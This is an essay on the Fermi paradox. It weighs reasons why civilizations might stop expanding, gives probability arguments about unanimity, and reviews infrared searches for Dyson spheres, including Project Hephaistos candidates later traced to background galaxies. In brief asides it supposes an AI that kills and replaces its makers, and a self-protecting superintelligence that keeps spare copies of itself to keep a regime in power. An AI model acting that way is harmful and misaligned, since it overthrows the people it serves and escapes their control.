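In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett give a reason why a civilization might turn away from growth on purpose. They start from research on cities, which found that economic output and some other measures grow faster than population. A typical exponent is 1.15, so a city with twice as many people produces about 2.2 times as much. If a whole civilization behaves like one connected city, and its output feeds further growth in the same way, its population *N* grows as

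d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^1.15

where *a* is a constant. Unlike ordinary exponential growth, this equation has *N* reaching infinity in a finite time. In practice, the civilization runs short of resources first and has to find an innovation, such as a new source of energy, to avoid collapse.

Each innovation postpones the crisis, but a larger population reaches the next one sooner. The time before the next crisis is proportional to the population to the power of −0.15. If the population grows tenfold between crises, each interval is about 71% as long as the last, so an interval of 100 years would be followed by intervals of 71, 50 and 35 years. Eventually the crises come faster than anyone can innovate, which Wong and Bartlett call "asymptotic burnout". A civilization that understood what was happening could choose stability and well-being instead of growth. Wong and Bartlett call this choice "homeostatic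 awakening", and suggest that such civilizations would no longer aim to expand and would be hard to detect.

It is unclear how far a pattern in human cities would apply to post-biological agents, which might decide exactly how many of themselves to run. Even if it did, a stable civilization would still have reasons to protect itself, and a population that stayed at 10 billion forever could launch one probe a year. Wong and Bartlett's argument makes stellar engineering less likely among civilizations that survive, but it rules out backups only if those civilizations want nothing except stability at home.

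### Wealth, cooperation and the value of another star

Vallstrom argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) that morality evolved as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation, and that AIs that evolve will face the same pressure to cooperate. On this account, cooperation becomes more useful as a society grows safer and richer, while additional resources bring smaller benefits, so advanced societies may have no incentive to colonize entire galaxies.

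If a civilization has diminishing returns, with its utility rising by 1 with each doubling as in the mosaic example, its second star adds 1 unit but its hundred-billionth adds only about 0.000000000014. Risking a war for that last star would be foolish, since losing could take away nearly everything the civilization has. Two wealthy neighbours with such preferences would usually do better to leave each other alone or work together.

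This is a strong reason not to fight over stars, but most stars may have no owner, and cooperative civilizations could divide those among themselves. Since self-copying probes use so little of the home system's resources, even a very small benefit might be enough to persuade a civilization to expand.

### Would machines want to spread?

Natural selection favours organisms that compete well and leave descendants, but engineers can build a machine with no tendency to do either. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and Livio suggest that a civilization of such machines might prefer to think quietly.

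A machine without an evolved urge to spread could still want resources because they would help it achieve another goal, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Evolution did not select humans for interstellar travel either. People who want to make such journeys are usually motivated by curiosity or ambition, which evolved for other purposes and which a machine could also have.

Natural selection could also act on machines that copy themselves. Suppose a normal probe makes two copies per generation, and one probe in a million has an error that makes it and its descendants produce three. If nothing corrected the error, the descendants of the faulty probe would outnumber the rest after 35 generations. This could turn a limited expansion into a larger one, though it could not start an expansion that nobody wanted. Rees and Livio's suggestion is most plausible for a long-lived mind that never makes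 independent copies of itself.

*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* raises a different objection. An AI aggressive enough to kill and replace its makers would probably have some interest in expanding. The objection is weaker if the makers handed over power willingly, or died out for some other reason and left the machines behind.

### Colonies that become enemies

A civilization might refuse to found colonies because it feared they would become hostile. Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2024 that conflict between colonies could lead to self-annihilation, and Émile Torres had earlier described a similar future for humanity in space. Colonies ten light-years apart would wait 20 years for the answer to a question, so no government could control both. Over thousands of years, their values and technology would diverge. Each might suspect the other of preparing to attack, and decide to attack first.

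A colony attacked by another might have very little warning. Suppose one colony launched a heavy projectile at 99% of the speed of light towards another ten light-years away. The light from the launch would arrive after ten years, and the projectile about five weeks later. A civilization able to send probes to other galaxies at such speeds could also use those probes as weapons. It might reasonably conclude that it was safer with all its members in one place, where they could watch one another.

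*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common government live in a state of war. The reply accepts that any plan for humanity's future in space should account for the possibility of vast suffering, but finds the picture largely flawed and unpersuasive. It also warns that people might take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

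Distance creates some causes of war but removes others. A colony with its own star would gain little by conquering another ten light-years away, and could not easily control it afterwards. Fear would remain a motive, but a colony that hid copies of itself elsewhere could retaliate after an attack, which would make striking first less attractive. War would also have to destroy every colony to leave a galaxy empty. If each of 100 colonies independently had a 90% chance of destruction, the chance that none survived would be less than one in 30,000.

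Independent colonies pose the greatest danger. A sealed archive that could only store information and answer questions would not start a war, but it could not rebuild a lost civilization by itself. The more a backup can do after a disaster, the more easily it could become a rival if no disaster happens. A civilization that could not make its backups both capable and loyal would have a reason to send only simple ones, or none.

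### Probes out of control

Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection, and argued that advanced civilizations might avoid building them. Ivliev replies that this is a reason to limit copying rather than abandon probes. He proposes machines that make only a few copies, check themselves regularly, and shut down under certain conditions. The civilization that launched them would also be able to switch off any of them.

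Remote control would be too slow by itself. If a probe 5,000 light-years away developed a fault, the news would take 5,000 years to reach home, and an order to shut down would take another 5,000 to arrive. If the number of faulty probes doubled every 1,000 years, there would be about 1,000 of them by then. The limits would therefore have to work inside every machine and keep working after many rounds of copying.

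A civilization that found self-copying probes too dangerous could build all its probes at home. Sending a 10-kilogram probe to each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with the wasteful engine from the earlier example, would take about 2.9 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in eight seconds. The probes and their fuel would together have the mass of an asteroid about two kilometres across. Some probes would have to work after a journey of several million years without replacing themselves, which may be impossible, but those sent to nearby stars would need to last only a few centuries. The fear of runaway copying therefore limits how far a cautious civilization can go, but gives it no reason to avoid nearby stars.

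Some civilizations might stay away from other worlds because they think it wrong to disturb the life there. Ivliev thinks they could still observe from orbit or from an airless moon. That would satisfy a rule against harming living things, but not a rule against watching them.

### Older rivals and hidden observers

Bostrom's exception for hidden rivals could apply even to a civilization that only slightly suspects someone is watching and would destroy anyone who expands. In the earlier example, backups reduced the risk of destruction by three percentage points, so the civilization would be safer without them if launching them had more than about a 3% chance of provoking a fatal attack.

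Staying at home may not hide a civilization, though. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and an older civilization with large telescopes could have noticed it at any time. A few small probes carrying backups would reveal much less than a swarm of collectors around a star, and they might help their makers survive an attack that would have come anyway. Fear of observers is therefore a better reason to avoid stellar engineering than to avoid sending such probes, unless the observers have machines in so many systems that they would notice any arrival.

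Observers who policed the whole galaxy would already have expanded through it, as would the guards of a waiting civilization. But perhaps nobody polices the galaxy and every civilization holds back out of fear. Each would see no engineered stars, wonder what had happened to anyone who tried to build them, and decide not to try. A civilization willing to take a small risk could test this fear by sending an untraceable probe to a distant, lifeless system, having it build something conspicuous there, and watching to see whether anyone destroyed it.

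## Would every civilization have to stop?

A civilization that built something conspicuous and saw nobody destroy it would have less to fear, and might fill the galaxy while all the others stayed hidden. Any explanation based on how civilizations behave has this weakness, because it must hold for nearly every civilization and faction for as long as they are able to expand. According to *Social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, more than half of the several dozen known explanations rely on assumptions about how extraterrestrial civilizations behave.

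### Hart's Vegans

Hart made the objection in 1975 with an imaginary species from the star Vega. Perhaps the Vegans of 600,000 BC cared only about contemplation and did not want to visit Earth. But cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC or 598,000 BC might have been less spiritual and more interested in space. Even if the Vegans never changed, their tastes would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Hart added that a mechanism that worked 90% of the time would not be enough.

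Hart doubted that anyone could find a theory that covered every case. The only technological species that social scientists have studied has colonized every part of the globe it could. He did not think this proved that other species behave like humans, but he saw no prospect of evidence that most behave in the opposite way. He also complained that astronomers had no way to test such explanations. This complaint is weaker against the claim that rational minds stop, because we can examine the reasoning without observing the minds.

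The astronomer and novelist David Brin called the same idea, that alien species will not all behave alike, the principle of non-exclusiveness, according to Centauri Dreams. Wright and colleagues extend the objection to groups within a species. The "monocultural fallacy" includes treating a whole species as a single culture. European culture before the 15th century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic to colonize the Americas, but a small part of it eventually did. Wright and colleagues expect distance to make a species less uniform, since colonies cannot act together if a message takes longer than a lifetime to arrive. They accept that faster-than-light communication would remove this obstacle.

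Distance may matter less to post-biological agents. A thousand copies of one machine could keep the same goal for a million years without communicating, if each copy checked itself for errors. But this would preserve a goal of expanding just as well as a goal of staying home.

### How close to unanimous?

Suppose that 1,000 civilizations in the galaxy become able to expand, and that each independently has a probability of 0.99 of stopping. The chance that they all stop is

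0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. On average, ten of them would expand. For an even chance of silence, each civilization would have to stop with a probability of about 0.9993, because 0.9993 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about one half.

If each civilization contains ten factions that can launch probes on their own, there are 10,000 choices instead of 1,000. For an even chance of silence, each faction must then have a probability of stopping of about 0.99993. If every faction also reconsiders once every million years for a billion years, there are 10 million choices, and the chance of expanding each time must be below about 7 in 100 million.

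These figures exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, because factions on the same planet share a history and can restrain one another, so their choices are not fully independent. It also matters whether an attempt to expand would succeed. If each of the 1,000 civilizations has a 1% chance of trying, but only one attempt in ten would fill the galaxy, the chance that none of them fills it rises from 4 in 100,000 to about 37%.

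The requirement is also easier to meet if there are fewer civilizations. If each of 69 civilizations has a 0.99 probability of stopping, there is an even chance that all of them stop. Wright and colleagues object that assuming only a few civilizations amounts to Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. That seems too strong, since a galaxy that had produced 69 spacefaring civilizations would be very different from one in which humanity was the first. But this defense of stopping does require giving up the claim that such civilizations arose in large numbers.

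Ellery's *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes a proposal by Dobler that different explanations might apply to different kinds of civilization. For example, 40% might halt, 30% destroy themselves, 20% turn inward and 9% wait. That would account for 99% of civilizations and leave the same ten expanders out of 1,000. Ellery points out that the explanations must keep covering every case as their shares change, and thinks that only stable factors, such as the difficulty of interstellar travel, are universal enough.

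### One cause for every case

The best reply to Hart is that civilizations' choices may not be independent. If 1,000 students work out 7 × 8, nearly all will write 56 without copying from one another. Similarly, if reason requires an advanced mind to stop, civilizations with nothing else in common could all reach that conclusion.

Let *r* be the probability that there is such a requirement and that every civilization follows it. If there is not, assume as before that each of *n* civilizations stops independently with probability *p*. Then

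P(silence) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*pⁿ*

With *r* = 0.01, *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000, this is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000043 ≈ 0.01004

The common requirement accounts for 99.6% of the probability of silence, even though we first gave it only a 1% chance of being true. If *r* were one in 1,000, the share would still be about 96%. So Hart's objection shows that if many civilizations arose and all of them chose to stop, they probably had a shared reason. It does not refute the view that advanced minds stop.

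The calculation does not show that the shared reason is likely. The total probability of silence is still only about 1%, and the calculation assumes that the 1,000 civilizations exist.

The common-cause explanation also assumes that there are no exceptions. Suppose every advanced mind would eventually conclude that it should stop, but each of 1,000 civilizations has a 1% chance of launching self-copying probes before then. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the common cause would not explain the silence. Even if the chance of an early launch is one in 1,000, the chance that none of them launches is only 37%. A civilization might need only good rockets and factories to launch its probes, and might not conclude that it should stop for another thousand years.

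A shared reason to stop also has to motivate agents with different goals. Better reasoning alone would not stop an agent that wants as many mosaics as possible, because more matter lets it make more of them. The shared reason would therefore have to be a moral truth that overrides every other goal, or a fact about the world that makes expansion bad for nearly any goal.

Alexander Berezin claims to have found such a fact. Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, defines agents so that they all try to keep as many future options as possible, and argues as follows:

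1. More matter gives an agent more options, so every agent hoards it.
2. The agent that starts with the most matter can reach new matter fastest, so its share of the total approaches 100%.
3. Agents may steal from one another. The effort of defending a store grows with its surface, while its contents grow with its volume, so the best store is a single sphere.
4. If the sphere keeps growing, it eventually collapses into a black hole.

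Berezin thinks foresight would not prevent the collapse, because an agent that paused for safety would lose out to its rivals. But an agent could avoid the danger without pausing by splitting its store into two equal spheres. Their total surface area would be only about 26% larger than the single sphere's, which seems a small burden compared with losing everything. The definition of an agent also excludes any that wants only one mosaic. Even if the argument worked, a civilization that had gathered enough matter to make a black hole would already have done a good deal of stellar engineering.

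### The danger of self-copying probes

Sagan and Newman's fear of runaway copying is a more plausible reason for every civilization to stop. The LessWrong post *Fermi paradox paper touching on FAI* mentions that mutated probes could wipe out their makers' homeworld. That would set back almost any goal, so the danger does not depend on what a civilization values.

The danger might not deter every civilization if engineers could control it. Ellery suggests copying a safeguard from living cells, which can divide only a limited number of times because the telomeres that protect the ends of their chromosomes wear down. A probe could contain a mechanical version that corrupts its memory after a set number of generations. Ellery estimates that colonizing the galaxy takes about 24 generations, so a limit of five would keep an expansion local. He adds that the probes would need several layers of protection.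 Some civilizations might still find the risk too great, but others might trust the safeguards, and a single civilization's misplaced trust would be enough to fill the galaxy with probes.

Sagan and Newman, quoted in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), also argued that aggressive civilizations do not last long after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so the survivors are those that have learned to live with others in mutual respect. They claimed that this adaptation must apply "with very high precision, to every state and every individual".

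If half of the 1,000 civilizations were aggressive and weapons destroyed 99% of those, five aggressive civilizations would still survive. The argument also treats expansion as a form of aggression. A peaceful civilization might strongly object to invading an inhabited planet but have no objection to sending a probe to a lifeless one.

Centauri Dreams reports that Sagan and Newman called Tipler's approach "solipsistic" because it treated humanity as unique, contrary to the Copernican principle that humans occupy no special place in the universe. Ellery uses the same principle to argue against them. Humans are now developing machines that can copy themselves, so if humans are typical, other civilizations should have developed them too. Humans may be typical only of young civilizations, and older ones may have learned not to build such machines, but then every older civilization must have learned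 this before it built a working probe.

### A single decision-maker

A civilization would be more uniform if a single authority controlled all of it. *Fermi's Paradox* discusses the "Hermit Hypothesis", on which intelligent beings never expand beyond their own planetary system or make themselves detectable. For this to hold, someone must be able to impose a single decision on every individual and group. That becomes harder as technology improves, because individuals tend to gain power. An average European in 2018 had resources comparable to those of an aristocrat in 1218. If any wealthy hobbyist could launch a probe, the civilization would have to prevent all of them from doing so.

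Permanent totalitarian rule is one thing that could stop every civilization from expanding. People might accept detailed surveillance to prevent a catastrophe, and a later government might use it to make itself impossible to remove. *Fermi's Paradox* suggests that many different crises could lead to the same kind of state, which would explain why unrelated civilizations ended up alike. But such a state might still be detectable. Oppressive societies built much of what remains of old human civilizations, and a dictator might want a similar monument on a larger scale, such as a portrait made by rearranging the local stars.

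The regime would also have to last. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, it would probably collapse within 700,000 years. For 1,000 such regimes to have an even chance of all lasting a billion years, each would need a yearly chance of collapse below one in a trillion. No human government has come close to being this stable, but a superintelligence that protected its goals and kept spare copies of itself might.

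A single ruler would remove the problem of factions within its own civilization, but a thousand such civilizations would still make a thousand choices. If each ruler stops with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them stop is 4 in 100,000, the same as before we counted factions.

### Expansion that comes to an end

Hart's objection assumes that an expansion, once under way, continues until it fills the galaxy. The physicist Claudius Gros questions this. Gros (2005), in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, supposes that civilizations alternate between expanding and stagnating, and that a colony need not inherit its founders' wish to expand. He treats each colony as a separate civilization. If *E* is the number of expanding civilizations and *S* the number of stagnant ones, then

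d*E*/d*t* = (*g* − *e*₁ − *c*₁)*E* + *c*₂*S* + *b*₁

d*S*/d*t* = *c*₁*E* − (*e*₂ + *c*₂)*S* + *b*₂

Here *g* is the rate at which an expanding civilization founds new ones, *c*₁ is the rate at which expanding civilizations become stagnant, and *c*₂ is the rate at which stagnant ones start expanding again. The two types die out at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and new civilizations of each type arise at rates *b*₁ and *b*₂. Gros thinks *c*₁ and *c*₂ are zero in Fermi's reasoning. If *c*₁ is large enough, the total number of civilizations settles at a stable level, which could be well above one per galaxy.

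Suppose an expanding colony founds a new one every 10,000 years, but loses interest after 8,000 years on average and never regains it. It then founds 0.8 colonies on average, each of which founds 0.8 more, and so on. The original civilization and its descendants add up to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5

so the expansion ends after about five systems. If interest lasts 12,000 years on average, each colony founds 1.2 others, and the expansion has about a one-in-six chance of never ending.

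The result also depends on whether colonies that have stopped expanding start again. If half of them do so before they die out, an average colony has two expanding phases instead of one. It founds 1.6 colonies instead of 0.8, and the number of colonies grows without limit. So Gros's explanation works only if colonies seldom regain interest in expanding, or if their expanding phases are short.

Gros allows for a few civilizations that never lose interest in expanding, and argues that they would be harmless because their colonies would increase only in proportion to time. One that founded a colony every 10,000 years for 10 billion years would found a million. If each of those led to five colonies in total, counting itself, there would be 5 million among the galaxy's hundred billion stars. But this assumes that every colony eventually loses interest. If one in 1,000 never did, the number of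 civilizations that never lose interest would double about every 1.4 million years, and would exceed the number of stars within about 50 million years if distance were no obstacle.

Gros says we know basically nothing about extraterrestrial civilizations, and relies on the fact that human societies change considerably within a few thousand years. His model suits colonies of living beings better than self-copying machines, which engineers would design to pass on their instructions accurately.

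### Selection among colonists

Gros assumes that every expanding colony has the same chance of losing interest, while Hanson considers colonies that differ. He assumes that colonies can act on their own values, that these values vary or change, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. If a wave of colonization lasts long enough under these conditions, the colonists at its front will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

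The fastest colonists can claim the most stars even if no one wants that outcome. Suppose one group advances at 10% of the speed of light and another at 9.9% because it pauses to enjoy each new system. After a million years, the faster group is 1,000 light-years ahead and reaches empty stars first. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, describes a similar contest between "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy lives, and "Locusts", who care only about expanding, and discusses how large the Locusts' advantage would be. A small advantage could decide who reaches new stars first, but it might not let the Locusts take stars that the Eudaimonians already defended.

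The same process would undermine Gros's explanation. If some colonies tend to stay interested in expanding for longer and pass this tendency on, their descendants will make up a growing share of all colonies, until the average colony founds more than one new colony.

Selection cannot start an expansion, however, because it needs a population of colonies that differ, and a civilization that never leaves home has no colonies. A civilization with backups around eight stars has eight places where a change of values could begin a larger expansion, so keeping an expansion small may be harder than never expanding. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that competition would determine how our descendants behaved unless they coordinated strongly enough to choose restraint.

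In Hanson's model, very rapid expansion could produce a quiet sky. Colonists who fell behind the front would hurry to catch up and have no time for large building projects, so the wave could leave behind quiet regions full of unused resources, with a few untouched systems such as ours. But Hanson also expects a wall of colonization at some distance from here, and perhaps rubbish and exhaust from the ships that passed through. He leaves open whether the model agrees with what astronomers observe.

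### Policing a galaxy

The first civilization to become capable of expansion could force restraint on all the others. Only its choice would then matter, so 1,000 civilizations would not have to agree. Sagan and Newman thought that advanced civilizations would have an interest in suppressing self-copying probes, and Berezin argues that any civilization that overcame its own urge to grow would have an incentive to constrain younger ones.

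The police could not do this from home. Suppose someone 10,000 light-years away starts an expansion that spreads at 1% of the speed of light. The news takes 10,000 years to reach the police, and their ships, travelling at 10% of the speed of light, take another 100,000 years to get there. By then, the expansion has spread 1,100 light-years in every direction and includes millions of star systems. If it spread as fast as the police ships travel, they might never catch up with its front.

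The police would therefore need machines stationed near every possible launch site before anyone launched. If the galaxy's disc is 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, they would need more than 2 million posts to have one within 100 light-years of every star. They could use fewer by watching only planets with life, but they would first have to find those planets, and would still need machines close to each one.

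To prevent others from expanding through the galaxy, a civilization would have to expand through it too. Wright and colleagues make the same point about "berserkers", hypothetical machines that spread through the galaxy and destroy all the life they find. Berserkers that could keep up with their victims' technology would themselves be an intelligent, spacefaring civilization that spanned the galaxy.

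Small police posts that used little power could leave the sky looking natural, but each would be a capable machine, far from supervision, with a star system's resources within reach. All 2 million would have to leave those resources alone for as long as they kept watch.

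## What have searches for stellar engineering found?

If a civilization enclosed distant stars, telescopes should be able to detect it, although they could not pick out small police posts around those stars. Astronomers have looked for such enclosures since the 1980s and have found no convincing example. How much this rules out depends on how bright the structures would be and at which wavelengths.

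### From starlight to waste heat

If collectors around a star absorb a fraction γ of its light (the covering factor), the star dims by that fraction in visible light. Unless the builders store energy, the collectors give off the same fraction of the star's original power as infrared waste heat.

Its temperature depends on its distance from the star. For a complete sphere that radiates only from its outer surface,

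*T* = (*L* / 4π*R*²σ)^(1/4)

where *L* is the star's power, *R* is the sphere's radius and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Around the Sun, a sphere at the Earth's distance would settle at about 394 kelvin, and one four times as far away would have half that temperature. Cooler objects shine at longer wavelengths. The peak, in micrometres, is at about 2,900 divided by the temperature, so it falls near 10 micrometres at 300 kelvin and near 29 at 100 kelvin. Sunlight peaks at about 0.5.

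Stars emit so little at these longer wavelengths that even a partial structure could outshine its star there. If a structure absorbed 10% of a Sun-like star's light, the star could be mistaken in visible light for a slightly smaller or more distant one. If the structure were at 300 kelvin, it would be about 65 times as bright as the star at 12 micrometres. At 100 kelvin, it would be less than twice as bright as the star at 12 micrometres, but over 200 times as bright at 22. At 30 kelvin, it would add less than 1% to the star's brightness at either wavelength, so a survey limited to those wavelengths would miss it.

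Dust is the main difficulty because, like a Dyson sphere, it absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. In the second paper from the *Project Hephaistos* search, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) point out that their model of a partial Dyson sphere is identical to the standard model of a thin disc of dust. Brightness at a few wavelengths therefore cannot show that a structure is artificial. A detailed spectrum might help. According to *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026), an artificial structure should have a smooth spectrum without the features that silicate dust produces.

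### Whole galaxies

The most extensive infrared data come from the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in 2010 at four wavelengths, including 12 and 22 micrometres. Wright and colleagues used its catalogue for the Ĝ survey, which looked for galaxies whose starlight was emerging as waste heat. Roger Griffith and colleagues published the main results in 2015.

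The survey covered about 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve as more than points. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared that the figure could be above 50%. These included Arp 220, a galaxy merger in which dust absorbs the light of many young stars.

If the survey would have detected every galaxy above the 85% mark, finding none in 100,000 implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 33,000 galaxies of the kind surveyed is above it. This is evidence against expansions that continue until they capture nearly all of a galaxy's light. It is much weaker evidence against smaller ones, because ordinary dust already converts a good part of the starlight in many galaxies to infrared. A civilization that used 1% of the Milky Way's starlight would have the output of about a billion average stars, and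 a survey like this one would not detect it from another galaxy.

### Five million stars

Individual stars are easier to interpret, since most old stars have little dust around them. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, began with a 2022 study of more than 100 million stars. Suazo and colleagues counted the stars that emit more infrared light than expected and treated the count as an upper limit on partial Dyson spheres. The limit depends on a structure's distance, its temperature and how much of the star it covers. The strictest limit is about one star in 100,000. They think the true share is probably much lower and may be zero, because dust and overlapping sources can produce the same excess.

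Their 2024 study looked for particular stars worth examining. It combined WISE data with near-infrared measurements and with distances from Gaia, a European satellite, and went through these steps:

1. About 5 million stars lay within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years. WISE had usable detections of about 320,000 of them at both 12 and 22 micrometres.
2. The team compared each star with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres, with temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin and covering factors of at least 0.1. A total of 11,243 stars matched well enough.
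3. A neural network, trained on images that the team had sorted by hand, removed stars that seemed to lie in glowing clouds of dust. This left 5,732.
4. Checks for signs of youth, unreliable distances and other problems reduced the number to 5,137, and a requirement for a clearer infrared signal reduced it to 368.
5. The team looked at the images of all 368. In 328 of them, light from another source overlapped with the star's, and 33 had other faults.

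Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G. All were M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. In the best-fitting models, the hypothetical structures around these stars had temperatures between 100 and 275 kelvin and absorbed 3% to 16% of the starlight.

The 2024 search could have missed some real structures. It discarded stars whose brightness varied, which would exclude a swarm with very large collectors passing in front of its star. It would also have discarded a Dyson sphere close to another infrared source. The search therefore does not set a stricter limit on how many stars have such structures.

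### What happened to the candidates

The candidates do not appear to be young stars, which often have enough dust to explain an infrared excess like this. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, studied all seven and added three similar stars, H, I and J. All ten had masses, sizes and surface gravities normal for mature M dwarfs. The team took spectra of five, and none showed the strong hydrogen emission expected of a young star still drawing in gas. Collisions between planets can leave an old star with a great deal of dust, but astronomers had never seen a disc of that kind around a mature M dwarf.

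A third possibility was that the visible light came from the star but the infrared came from another object, such as a distant galaxy behind the star. WISE could confuse the two because it cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The galaxy would need to be very faint in visible light, like "hot dust-obscured galaxies", in which thick dust surrounds a giant black hole that is taking in matter.

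In 2024, Tongtian Ren and colleagues found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Sharper radio images then showed that the source near G was the active core of a distant galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues measured where the infrared light of the other nine was centred. For B, the centre lay about 3 arcseconds from the star and coincided with the radio source. For C, it fell within half an arcsecond of a faint object that is probably a galaxy. The team considered the evidence of contamination strong for B and C, suggestive for A, ambiguous for E, F, H and J, and weak for D and I.

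A candidate with no detected radio source could still be explained by a dust-obscured galaxy. Ren and colleagues checked 144 known galaxies of this type and found radio detections for only 12.

The James Webb Space Telescope, which produces far sharper infrared images than WISE, observed D and E in 2025. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the temperature inferred for these candidates would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so its glow would have appeared at the star's position. Instead, at 15 micrometres, the star contributed only about 2% of the light for D and 10% for E. Spectra confirmed that the rest came from far beyond the Milky Way. Wherever the team could separate the star's own light, it matched that of an ordinary M dwarf.

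Candidate D's infrared light had seemed to come from the star itself, and older images had shown little sign of contamination, but there was a galaxy behind the star. The evidence of contamination is also weak for candidate I, so it may have a galaxy behind it too.

Suazo and colleagues may have underestimated how many coincidences would survive their search. They estimated a chance of about 1.2 in 100,000 that a suitable galaxy lay within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star, and applied it to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind them made them appear bright enough to detect. Applied to all 5 million stars, the same chance gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 unrealistic too, because other steps in the search would have removed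 many of them. They think it entirely possible that dusty galaxies, fainter than those astronomers usually study, explain all seven original candidates.

As of 2026, galaxies account for D, E and G and probably for B and C, while the others need sharper images. There is no independent evidence of an artificial structure around any of them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* mentions another 2024 search, by Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg, that produced 54 candidates with excess infrared light. That excess alone is no better evidence of artificial structures around those stars than it was for D and E.

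### Would a computer look different?

These searches mostly assume structures at a few hundred kelvin, but a Dyson sphere built for computing might be hotter. In 2023 Jason Wright, who led the Ĝ survey's first paper, analysed such spheres using the thermodynamics of radiation and found that a limited amount of material is generally best used to build a small, hot sphere. He also found little or no advantage in a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

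By a rough calculation, small spheres get more computing out of the same material. Under Landauer's limit, halving a computer's temperature lets it erase twice as many bits with the same power. But a sphere around a star needs four times the radius, and so 16 times the surface area, to have half the temperature. With that much material, an agent could instead enclose 16 stars at the higher temperature and do 16 times as much computing as one small sphere, rather than twice as much.

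Very cold spheres would need enormous amounts of material. A complete sphere around the Sun would need about 30,000 times the area of one at the Earth's distance to cool to 30 kelvin. If its collectors were made of rock a millimetre thick, they would have roughly nine times the mass of all the Sun's planets. Much thinner collectors would need less material, but the advantage of cold computing still applies most clearly to agents that use little power and so have little heat to get rid of.

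If Wright is correct, the 2024 search may have looked in the wrong temperature range for some computers. Suazo and colleagues modelled spheres at 100 to 700 kelvin. A sphere at 1,000 kelvin would still produce a large infrared excess, but it would shine most brightly at about 3 micrometres, so a search for it would have to give more weight to shorter wavelengths.

### After the builders stop

If an agent built a swarm of collectors and then ended itself, the collectors would probably not last long by astronomical standards. *Ground to Dust*, a 2025 paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki, examines what happens to such a swarm when nobody steers it, according to Centauri Dreams.

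A swarm that covers a star from every direction needs orbits tilted at many different angles. Its builders can arrange these so that the collectors never meet, but the gravity of planets and passing stars, and the pressure of starlight, gradually disturb them. Once the orbits cross, the typical time before a collector is hit is roughly

orbital period / covering factor

For a disordered swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun with a covering factor of 0.1, this is only about ten years. The collisions are so fast that each can produce hundreds of fragments capable of destroying other collectors. The fragments break one another into smaller pieces until only dust and gas remain.

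An abandoned swarm's lifetime therefore depends mainly on how long its orbits stay orderly. Lacki finds that even a minimal swarm has a collision time of less than a million years. In the Solar System, Jupiter's gravity would destroy a large swarm within several hundred thousand years.

Suppose 1,000 civilizations had each built a swarm at some random time in the past 10 billion years and abandoned it soon afterwards. If each swarm lasted another million years, there would be only about a 10% chance that any still existed today, so finding none would be weak evidence that nobody had ever built one. Dust from a swarm that had broken up might glow for a while longer, but it would look much like the remains of colliding planets.

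Builders could prevent the decay. Lacki considers machines that steer the collectors, repair them and recycle wreckage into new ones, and builders who eject troublesome planets from the system. A swarm maintained this way could remain visible for as long as the machines worked. The searches are therefore better at testing for agents that stop expanding but keep using their collectors than for agents that dismantle themselves. Even a galaxy with most of its stars enclosed could look natural again a few million years after its civilization ended itself, if no machines were left to maintain the swarms.

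### What the surveys can and cannot see

An agent that absorbed a millionth of a Sun-like star's output and ran at 300 kelvin would add about 0.06% to the star's brightness at 12 micrometres, too little for these surveys to detect. A small probe would add far less, and a cold computer far from any star would have no bright companion to draw astronomers' attention.

| Possible outcome | What the surveys establish | Main limitation |
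|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-wide energy use | Excluded above 85% of starlight in the roughly 100,000 galaxies that Wright and colleagues searched; constrained between 50% and 85% | Natural dust can hide smaller shares |
| Isolated engineered stars | Constrained to at most about 1 star in 100,000 in the most favourable case | The same share would allow about a million in a galaxy of 100 billion stars |
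| Compact cold computers | Almost nothing | They may use little power and emit it at wavelengths beyond the range of WISE |
| Small probes | Nothing | Their waste heat is far too faint to detect around another star |
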